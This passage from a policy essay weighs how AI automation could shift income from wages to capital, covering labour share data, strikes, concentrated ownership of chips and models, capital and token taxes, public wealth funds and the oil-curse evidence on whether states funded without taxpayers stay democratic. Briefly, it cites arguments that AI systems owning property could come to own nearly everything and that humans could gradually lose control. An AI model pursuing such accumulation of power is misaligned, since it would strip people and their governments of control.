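In *Discussion*, their comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also object that Restrepo's main model leaves out the limits that land, energy and rare minerals could place on growth. Restrepo concedes that a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for such resources.

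Their political objection matters more here. Restrepo assumes that firms pay workers the full value of what they add. If the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, they might be able to pay workers less. Restrepo's guarantee on wages would then depend on bargaining power that workers had lost.

The discussants also expect a slow transition. Microprocessor performance per dollar grew by 48% a year around 2000 but by only 8% a year by 2013. A 2024 analysis of jobs with visual tasks estimated that people would remain cheaper than automation in many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. However, the chip figures stop before the boom in specialised AI chips, which have kept improving for longer, and better algorithms have made up for much of the slowdown.

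### Would people still pay for people?

Some services lose their point if a machine provides them. A football fan wants to watch people play. This could in principle keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell builds the case for this idea carefully and then explains why he doubts it. (An earlier essay, which he wrote with Dwarkesh Patel, dealt with inherited wealth.)

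His example has two goods, one that machines make and one that people provide, such as live music. Satisfaction equals 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine goods can supply up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But as machines multiply, people have so many machine goods that doubling the quantity again is worth almost nothing to them. The number of musicians is still limited, so spending shifts towards them until labour's share of income approaches 100%.

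Trammell thinks this will probably fail in practice. Human services are not the only scarce thing. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Time is scarce too, and people who spend an evening at a concert give up whatever astonishing entertainment machines could provide in that time. His main reason is that companies keep inventing new things to want. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because rivals brought out hundreds of alternatives. Similarly, people in Mongolia came to spend their income on cars and phones, though someone there in the year 1000 might have predicted that they would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could use and spend the rest on singers.

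He therefore expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run, with human services only slowing the decline. He takes no firm view on wages. Even if the labour share doesn't fall that far, a handful of star performers might collect most of it.

His formula also has an implication for strikes that he doesn't discuss. Suppose L is 1 and machine goods are so plentiful that nearly all spending goes on human services. If every worker then went on strike, total satisfaction would fall by about 6%. Workers could therefore receive almost all national income and still be unable to bring the country to a halt. Their money would buy influence in other ways, but they could not threaten to leave anyone cold or hungry by striking.

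Workers in non-essential jobs could still gain something by striking. A footballers' strike on the day of a cup final would cost the organisers a lot of money, and a strike by hotel staff could badly damage a resort's summer trade. Strikes like these can raise pay at one employer or in one industry, up to the point where customers switch to a machine or do without. They seem much less likely to force a government to hold an election. Restrepo makes a similar comparison at the end of his chapter, arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that they would not be missed in an economy with AGI.

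### Employer power and strikes over automation

The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with close ties to trade unions, thinks people in this debate are blaming technology for the results of policy. In its view, typical American workers have fallen behind since 1979 because politicians let unions weaken, left the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerated high unemployment.

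Some of its evidence is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on automation. Workers shifted between occupations about half as fast in the 2000s as they had between 1940 and 1980, even though computers were spreading. In the late 1990s, when the internet arrived and productivity grew quickly, low unemployment brought good wage growth to most workers. Other rich countries had different results with the same technology. Between 2000 and 2022, the employment rate of people with a high-school education but no degree fell from 77% to 71% in the United States and rose from 70% to 83% in Germany.

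The institute also describes how employers use technology for control. Trucking companies first installed tracking boxes to check that drivers rested. Some now use them to pay only for the hours when the lorry is moving. The same boxes could prove that a driver had spent six unpaid hours in a queue at a port. The institute argues that the strong trucking union of the 1950s would have rejected the way employers use them.

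The evidence runs only to about 2023, and the institute accepts that AI might be an exception. The bargaining example shows how it could be. Suppose a worker gets 80% of the surplus with a strong union and only 20% alone. With no machine, the unionized worker earns 84 and the isolated worker earns 36. With a machine that does the job for 50, they earn 44 and 26, and with one that does it for 20, both earn 20. The institute is probably right that power explains much of the past, but bargaining power affects wages less as the surplus shrinks.

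A union can protect its bargaining power by keeping out machines that would replace its members. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas. They returned after three days with an offer of a 62% pay rise over six years, and the two sides agreed on rules for automation the following January. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and ties some new equipment to job guarantees. Since the ports cannot install machines that would load ships without dockworkers, another strike in 2030 should disrupt them about as much as the last one.

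Video-game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI copies of their voices and movements, and stayed out for almost eleven months. Their agreement requires companies to get a performer's consent before using a digital replica and to disclose how they use it. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so that a company cannot replace a striking performer with her own replica.

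The difference between three days and eleven months fits the distinction between essential and non-essential work, although the two industries differ in many other ways. In both cases, the workers bargained while employers still needed them. When the contracts expire, a union that could no longer disrupt anything would struggle to renew such terms.

### What the recent data show

So far AI has not caused mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, examined American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no sign of job losses across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

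Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers. Base pay has hardly changed, whereas in the bargaining example the wage falls before anyone loses a job. This may be because firms find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut pay. The pay data also exclude bonuses and shares.

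Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks once they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But the gap remains after excluding technology firms or adjusting for higher interest rates. In a 2025 Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations they studied.

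The overall American job market also looks ordinary. Layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million in September 2026, and 3.4 million people quit their jobs that month, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Real hourly pay in the third quarter was 1.0% higher than a year earlier. Wages would have collapsed by about the middle of 2026 if Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario had started when Hinton made his guess.

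Even so, the labour share fell to 53.0% of output in American business outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (Main Street Independent, 2026) reports a similar decline in a broader measure, with pay and benefits on course to make up less than half of national income over a full year for the first time since 1929. A high-elasticity economy would produce this combination of rising pay and a shrinking labour share, but a single year proves little. Only one quarter earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported a 0.1% fall in real hourly pay over the year.

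AI cannot explain most of this decline, because most of it came too early. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business measure peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has been between 54% and 57% for most of the years since 2010. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among the causes, which is closer to the Economic Policy Institute's account than to Restrepo's. The sharp drop since the start of 2025 fits the timing of AI better, but nobody has yet separated AI's effect from those of the other causes.

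Not all of the money that workers no longer receive becomes profit. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the economist Ray Perryman cites an estimate that nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Heavy spending on computers raises that figure because computers wear out quickly. Taxes take about another 10 cents. Even after subtracting both, the share going to profits, interest and rent has risen from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%. Some of that income reaches workers through their retirement accounts.

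## Who owns the AI that does the work, and could ownership be spread?

Workers who lose wages to machines could recover some of that income by owning the machines, directly or through shares. Unlike an allowance, ownership can also give people leverage, because shareholders can vote out a company's directors and the owner of a machine can refuse to rent it out. Whether ownership could do this for most people depends on who has it now and whether it tends to spread.

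### From chip factories to household shares

Productive AI depends on several kinds of property, some far more concentrated than others.

| Layer | Main owners | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | No rival |
| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung and Intel, both well behind |
| Chip design | Nvidia | AMD, Google and others |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta | Several large firms and many small ones |
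| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | Fierce, with free models close behind |
| Robots | The factories that use them | Many makers and many owners |

The best public figures on large computing clusters come from a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. Their data cover perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Within that sample, clusters in the United States had about 75% of the computing power and clusters in China about 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. In *Position*, a 2026 paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez contrast a "Compute North" that has the chips with a "Compute South" that must rent them.

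Robots have far more owners. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories in China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and factories usually own the robots they use. But a more general robot may run on software that its owner rents from an AI company. If the company cut off the software, the owner would be left with a robot that didn't work.

Anyone can buy shares in most of the companies in the table, but most people own few or none. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10% of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own directly or through mutual funds, and the richest 1% hold about half. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no stock at all. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their early money privately, so small savers could invest only indirectly, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which had a stake in OpenAI.

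Owning shares does not always bring control. Mark Zuckerberg has about an eighth of Meta's shares but roughly three-fifths of the votes, because his shares carry extra voting rights. When a worker's pension is invested in an index fund, the fund's managers usually vote on her behalf.

Economic power is still fairly dispersed when measured by share of world output. *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of that output and no company earns even 1%.

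### Are AI companies natural monopolies?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable AI models to tend towards natural monopoly. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman hold a similar view, and in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* they say that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies.

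Ownership of AI may concentrate for two reasons. Training a model costs a huge amount up front, while answering each additional question costs very little, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Those customers also generate data that the firm can use to improve its model, which attracts more customers.

Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) disputes both. Whether the high cost of training limits competition depends on the size of the market. By their estimates for 2025, a model might cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and bring in more than $10 billion. Several firms can afford to compete in such a market.

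Companies behind the leader can also catch up for much less money. The cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months, so a model that took $1 billion to train would take about $125 million two years later. Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine the price of laying railway track falling that fast in the nineteenth century. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the cost of the research behind the model.

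They also argue that user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Well-designed problems are more useful for this than millions of ordinary conversations.

Falling prices support their view. In 2025, OpenAI launched its o3 model at $10 per million tokens of input (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes). A few months later, it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis yet for antitrust action.

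This argument depends on followers staying about six months behind. If AI systems took over most AI research, progress could speed up so much that a six-month lead would matter as much as a lead of several years does today. A leader could also keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. Many of the free models come from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, which could stop releasing them.

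Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models. Power in those markets can also spread to the market for models. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over its competitors'.

Competition between models might not spread wealth very far, as an illustration by Goldstein and Salib shows. They imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, about six times its present size, in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds each company's profit to 1% of revenue, or $100 billion. They suggest such a world could be more equal than today's, because shareholders in AI companies would get so little of the gain. But if the companies charge little more than the cost of energy and computing, the suppliers of those receive about $39.6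 trillion a year. Goldstein and Salib accept that a supplier with market power could capture much of it.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach a compatible result from theory in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Once AI can do all essential work, companies can copy the software onto any suitable hardware, so hardware becomes the scarce resource. In their model, the share of income going to AI software may rise sharply for a while but eventually falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots.

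Even fierce competition between chip-makers would not prevent this. It would remove excess profits, but the owners would still earn an ordinary return on an enormous amount of capital. Antitrust law can break up a monopoly without changing how many households own shares.

### Trammell and Patel's forecast

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over the generations because rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They think the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor used to be below 1 and that AI will push it above 1.

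Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares. If all income came from capital, and every household held its wealth in the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise to match wealth inequality. But the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses are no use in robot production, so income inequality could be nearer 0.95. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

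Wealth inequality would keep rising if the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose one family has ten times the wealth of another. The richer family earns 10% a year and reinvests all of it, while the poorer family earns 8% and spends half of that. After 50 years, the richer family has about 165 times as much wealth as the other. Today, the poorer family's children might catch up by training as surgeons or starting a firm. With full automation, AI would do the work of surgeons and entrepreneurs, and its owners would collect the income.

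Some of the best returns may also be closed to small investors. Privately held firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Companies usually sell shares to the public to get access to more money, and Trammell and Patel point out that few would bother if a handful of people held nearly all the money. AI might make it easier to pool small savings, but they doubt this would close the gap.

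The same logic applies between countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by combining foreign equipment with their own underused workers. If the equipment no longer needed workers, each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it already had.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In a note added on 3 January 2026, they agree that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue returned to everyone in equal payments, would not discourage saving. But it would let ownership keep concentrating. A tax on land and other natural resources would not slow growth or drive anything abroad, but it could not raise more than those resources earn, about 5% of world income.

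The tax would need to be global because investors can easily build their next factory elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor earns 5% a year and reinvests all the earnings in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the capital in around a decade. If returns are 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. A low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world combined and become too strong for anyone to punish.

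A health workers' union in California campaigned for a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, and several billionaires left the state before 1 January 2026, the date that would decide who owed it. Redirecting new investment is easier than moving house, so investment would probably move to avoid a tax more readily than people do.

### Objections and replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. For that to happen, either people would need to have no advantage in any task, or capital would have to grow without limit. Rapid progress could limit that growth by making existing machines lose value faster. If savers want a 3% annual return and machines lose 30% of their value each year, investors need a 33% return before depreciation to keep building, no matter how many machines already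 exist. This objection is weaker if better technology also makes replacement machines cheaper, a possibility Albrecht discusses. A fall in the labour share to 20% or 30% would still be a huge change.

His objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn a 5% return after tax. With a 50% tax on returns, a machine must earn 10% before anyone will build it. Investors build fewer machines until returns rise that far, and with fewer machines to work with, people earn lower wages. Making the tax global would not solve this, because savers could still spend their money instead of investing it.

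Which side is right depends on how far automation has gone. Suppose a 20% tax on capital income shrinks the economy by a quarter, and the government gives all the revenue to workers.

| Workers' income per 100 of output before the tax | Wages before | Wages after | Transfers | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital earns 33, workers earn 67 | 67 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Capital earns 90, workers earn 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 21 |

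The tax hurts the people it should help if income is split roughly as it is today, but it doubles their income if automation is nearly complete. A government that taxed capital heavily too early could prove Albrecht right, but if it waited too long, the owners might be powerful enough to block the tax. Trammell and Patel admit that the tax would also slow growth, so the loss would get bigger every year.

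The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds the imagined world implausible because it seems odd to him that AI could become so capable and still obey human owners under the property law of 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Thompson in *Dos Capital* and argues that if AI systems could own property, the ones that invested best would eventually own nearly everything. Even if they could not, he adds, property rights would last only as long as those with real power chose to respect them. These objections are a serious problem for forecasts about which family will own a galaxy, but they matter less for the next few decades, provided that AI systems obey their owners.

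Mowshowitz also asks why inequality would matter if everyone were rich. According to Mowshowitz, Patel replied in an addendum that critics had misunderstood him and that he objects to the inequality itself. Patel thinks it would be hard to justify the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily take the $10 million if the political system were stable. He thinks the better argument against inequality is that enough wealth soon becomes power.

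Trammell and Patel hope that ordinary people could keep some power by other means. They suggest that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that societies might find a way to give everyone enough destructive power to "demand a say". They do not explain how to do this without giving millions of people dangerous weapons. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz also cites, replies that people's share of the capacity for violence would fall towards zero along with their share of capital.

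### How wealth becomes political influence

In *AI's Economic Peril* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2023), Bell and Korinek describe a feedback loop. Inequality weakens democracy by giving the rich more influence and feeding corruption, populism and public anger. A weaker democracy is less able to tax and regulate the rich, so inequality grows. In a 2024 summary, they warn that a sudden loss of many jobs could speed up this loop.

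*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, adds a reason to expect this from AI companies in particular. The computing needed to train and run AI has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets. This gives the industry a stronger interest in regulatory capture, which means steering the officials who are supposed to regulate it. A company that has spent $10 billion on a data centre cannot move it, so it has good reason to influence whoever decides its electricity supply and taxes. The company can also threaten to build the next one elsewhere.

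AI money is already prominent in American elections. In 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation. As long as AI's owners disagree, each side has a reason to appeal to voters, but they may have more in common on taxing capital.

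The economist Krugman argues that America was already strongly oligarchic when AI arrived. He calls concentrated wealth both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2025) predicts that the trend could leave only a façade of democracy.

High inequality does not always have this effect. South Africa was a democracy when it had the highest income inequality on record, and in 2024 its governing party lost its majority and accepted the result. But South Africa's rich and its government still depended on ordinary people, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen without that dependence.

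Bell and Korinek recommend intervening at several points in the loop, through stronger unions, antitrust enforcement, public funding for election campaigns and limits on officials moving between government and industry. They would also stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. These measures would be easiest to pass while people's work still gave them leverage.

### Who would hold the asset?

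Remedies that pay people the same amount can give them very different amounts of control.

| Remedy | Who holds the asset | Who could end the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | The present owners | Any government that changes the budget |
| Tax on AI tokens | The present owners | The government, or companies that avoid the tax |
| Public wealth fund | The state | Whoever controls the fund |
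| Capital accounts | Each citizen | A government willing to confiscate property |
| Allotted computing power | Data-centre operators, while citizens hold a claim | The operators, or a government that cancels the claims |

A cash transfer is the simplest option. Giving $12,000 a year to 340 million people, roughly the US population, would cost about $4.1 trillion. That is about 13% of annual American output (a little over $30 trillion), well over half of current federal spending, and roughly equal to all American corporate profits. A country could pay for this by cancelling some existing benefits and raising taxes a great deal.

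Rapid growth would make a $12,000 payment much easier to fund. If American output grew by 10% a year for 20 years, the same payment would take only about 2% of it. But the payment would then be tiny compared with everyone else's income, and it would have to rise to about $81,000 to keep its original share of output. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend tying payments to the country's capital income. They also expect owners to lobby for payments that grow more slowly.

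### Taxing tokens

A token tax charges AI providers a percentage of what customers pay to use their AI. Irwin and colleagues favour it because it applies where the customer is, so a country with no data centres could still collect it. Companies could not avoid it by moving their computers abroad.

Collecting the tax is harder. A company might report too few tokens, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort inspectors would examine the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues say that nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two steps. A firm could also avoid buying tokens by downloading a free model and running it on its own computers. Foreign pressure is another risk, since the United States threatened tariffs on countries that taxed its digital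 companies.

The tax would also miss much of the automation that worries people. Irwin and colleagues would charge it only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so an insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would not pay it. The revenue might be small too. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a rate of 3%. If AI companies sold $1 trillion of services a year, that would raise $30 billion, or $88 for each American. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to become irrelevant in the long run, as income moves from software to hardware. A tax on chips or robots would keep its base for longer.

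### What a fund would have to own

A government could own part of the AI companies through a public wealth fund, which buys or receives shares and pays people from the returns. In 2021, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a version in which large companies would pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. In April 2026, OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund to give every American a stake in AI's growth. OpenAI did not specify how much of the money would come from AI companies.

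A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need about $102 trillion to cover $4.1 trillion a year.

| Comparison | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Fund needed to pay every American $12,000 a year | $102 trillion |
| World output in a year | $110 trillion |
| All listed shares in the world (end of 2024) | $127 trillion |
| All listed American shares (end of 2025) | $70 trillion |
| American output in a year | $30 trillion |

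Even if the fund owned every listed American company, it would still be more than $30 trillion short. If it held a tenth of those companies, it could pay each person about $820 a year. If the government saved 1% of output, or $300 billion, every year for 30 years and earned 5% above inflation, the fund would reach about $20 trillion and could pay each person about $2,300 a year.

AI could make the target easier to reach by raising the value of shares, but only if the fund buys them before the price rises. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that treats early public ownership as a kind of insurance. If AI turns out to be less valuable than people expect, the shares are worth less, but people still have their jobs.

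A fund that met the full target would also concentrate power in a new way. Its managers could choose the directors of nearly every large company in the country, and the government could choose the managers. Norway and Alaska already pay for public benefits from resource funds, but those funds are much smaller relative to the companies they invest in.

### Accounts and computing power for individuals

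Universal basic capital would give the shares to citizens themselves. Under one plan that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would hand part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. Each company's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters abroad would not help it avoid contributing. Growiec and colleagues prefer this to taxing capital and paying out the revenue, partly because citizens' income would grow automatically with the country's capital.

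They add that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these holdings. Sales helped concentrate ownership in Russia after the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of Russian industry. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also mean that an owner could never threaten to sell. Her remaining influence would come from voting, and only if the shares carried votes and she cast them herself.

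The United States has started a very small programme of this kind. A 2025 law created "Trump accounts", which could begin taking contributions on 4 July 2026. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American shares. At 7% a year above inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, and a 4% annual payout would then be about $135. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, which is easier for richer families, so the accounts could widen the gap in share ownership they are meant to narrow.

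Altman has also suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of an AI system's computing power to use, sell or give away. This would be worth most if hardware became the economy's main bottleneck, as Growiec and colleagues expect. It could also restore something like the power to strike. If citizens held half of a country's computing power and refused to rent it out, they could halt a large part of production. They would need a way to stop the data centres from running their share without permission, because otherwise it would give them no more leverage than an allowance.

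## Would a government funded by machines still answer to its citizens?

Most schemes for spreading ownership need a government to levy the tax, run the fund or stop people selling their shares. They will work only if that government still cares what its citizens want once it no longer depends on taxing their wages. In the average rich country, income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, while taxes on company profits bring in little more than a tenth. Full automation could reverse those proportions.

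### The intelligence curse

In 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predicted that a government funded by machines would neglect its people, a problem they called the intelligence curse. They took the name from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up poorer and less free than countries with more varied economies.

Their argument starts with why governments and companies treat people well now. People earn them money and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes gets richer as its citizens become more productive, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Educated citizens with secure rights can then press for more. Companies behave similarly. Software firms, for example, gave engineers free meals and laundry because a rival might otherwise have hired them.

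In a rentier state, the government gets its money from a resource such as oil. A better school does not raise oil revenue, so the ruler has no financial reason to build one. Drago and Laine expect AI to put every country in this position. A few companies would control the AI systems, chips and power supply, and governments would live on taxes from those companies. Neither the companies nor the governments would gain anything by training a nurse or an accountant, so spending on people could shrink even if nobody wished them harm. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that somebody must still pay those teachers, and governments would have no incentive to do so.

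They think this curse would be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to build other industries, but AI keeps improving. AI could also replace the engineers and clerks an oil state still has to employ.

Their example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weak. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals, and almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But those minerals are still in the ground, where they earn the government nothing, and decades of war explain much of the poverty.

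A more general objection is that voters can make governments support people whose labour nobody needs. Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, is the largest programme in the American federal budget, and politicians rarely dare to cut it. But retired people have working children, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves. If nearly everyone lived on government payments, there would be no working majority with the same reason to defend those payments.

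### Drift without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and his co-authors, explains how citizens could lose influence even under well-meaning leaders. The paper argues that a state's dependence on taxpayers, police and officials may restrain it more than elections do, and that people overlook this dependence because no state has ever done without it.

Each step away from a government's dependence on its citizens could look sensible. A tax office might buy an AI system because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. A ministry might let AI draft regulations because rival countries now write theirs in days. Citizens might welcome the results, including less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing laws meant. If the government then restricted a civil liberty,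 citizens would have little left to withhold in response.

This account also raises a problem for redistribution. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an allowance, it would gain leverage over its citizens. Officials could, for example, delay payments to a town that kept electing their opponents.

In the paper's most extreme scenarios, human leaders lose control too. The argument is based more on reasoning than data, and it relies heavily on competition between states. Rich countries already compete with each other, yet they spend far more on pensions and health care than on weapons. So competition is a better explanation for why a government would automate its tax office than for why a much richer government would stop paying pensions.

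### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Both arguments use oil states as evidence. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the link with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and compared the score with its oil and mineral exports five years earlier. He also allowed for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

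In his results, a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farming employs many people and provides little revenue that the government can easily collect. Oil also lowered scores more in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a country of 20 million people would lose 0.93 points after finding oil worth $10 billion a year if its income per person had been $800, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000.

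Ross then looked for reasons for the link between oil and less democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on sales, incomes and profits were more democratic. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so taxation seems to explain only part of the link. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces. Ross's tax measure combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people, so it cannot show whether a government funded by taxes on AI companies would behave like an oil state.

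Countries with oil may differ from others in ways nobody has measured. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, a result he reported in a footnote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centered their 2011 study on this objection. Using data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of these countries, tended to rise in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. In their main statistical model, which covered 163 countries up to 2006 and compared each country with itself over time, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

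*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reran the model on the same data but allowed oil's effect to change around 1980. Before the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. A dictator could then use that money to cut taxes and buy support.

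The yearly chance of a transition to democracy changed at about the same time:

| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a dictatorship without oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic within twenty years, and one with oil about a 27% chance. Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's country histories lack a comparison group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy.

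The size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the averages include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, and later reanalyses conflict on whether the effect after 1980 is real.

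*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed countries whose oil production had passed its peak. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries. War or bad management can also cut oil production, so the decline is not a perfect experiment. But governments appear to share more power when they lose income that did not depend on their citizens.

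The evidence best supports the fairly narrow claim that oil helps dictatorships last, which *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) also makes in a review of the research. The evidence that oil money destroys established democracies is much weaker.

Oil may even have helped democracy in Latin America. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning's explanation is that oil money lets a government pay for welfare without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from voters. AI income could do the same if it went to the state. But if the rich owned the AI, voters would mainly want to tax the AI income.

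### Norway, Alaska and Oman

When Norway found a large oil field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had an honest civil service and a free press. Its parliament later put the oil money into a fund that is now worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. A budget rule limits spending from the fund to roughly what the fund is expected to earn. Norwegians also kept paying high taxes on their wages and purchases, so their government still depended on their work. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its taxpayers.

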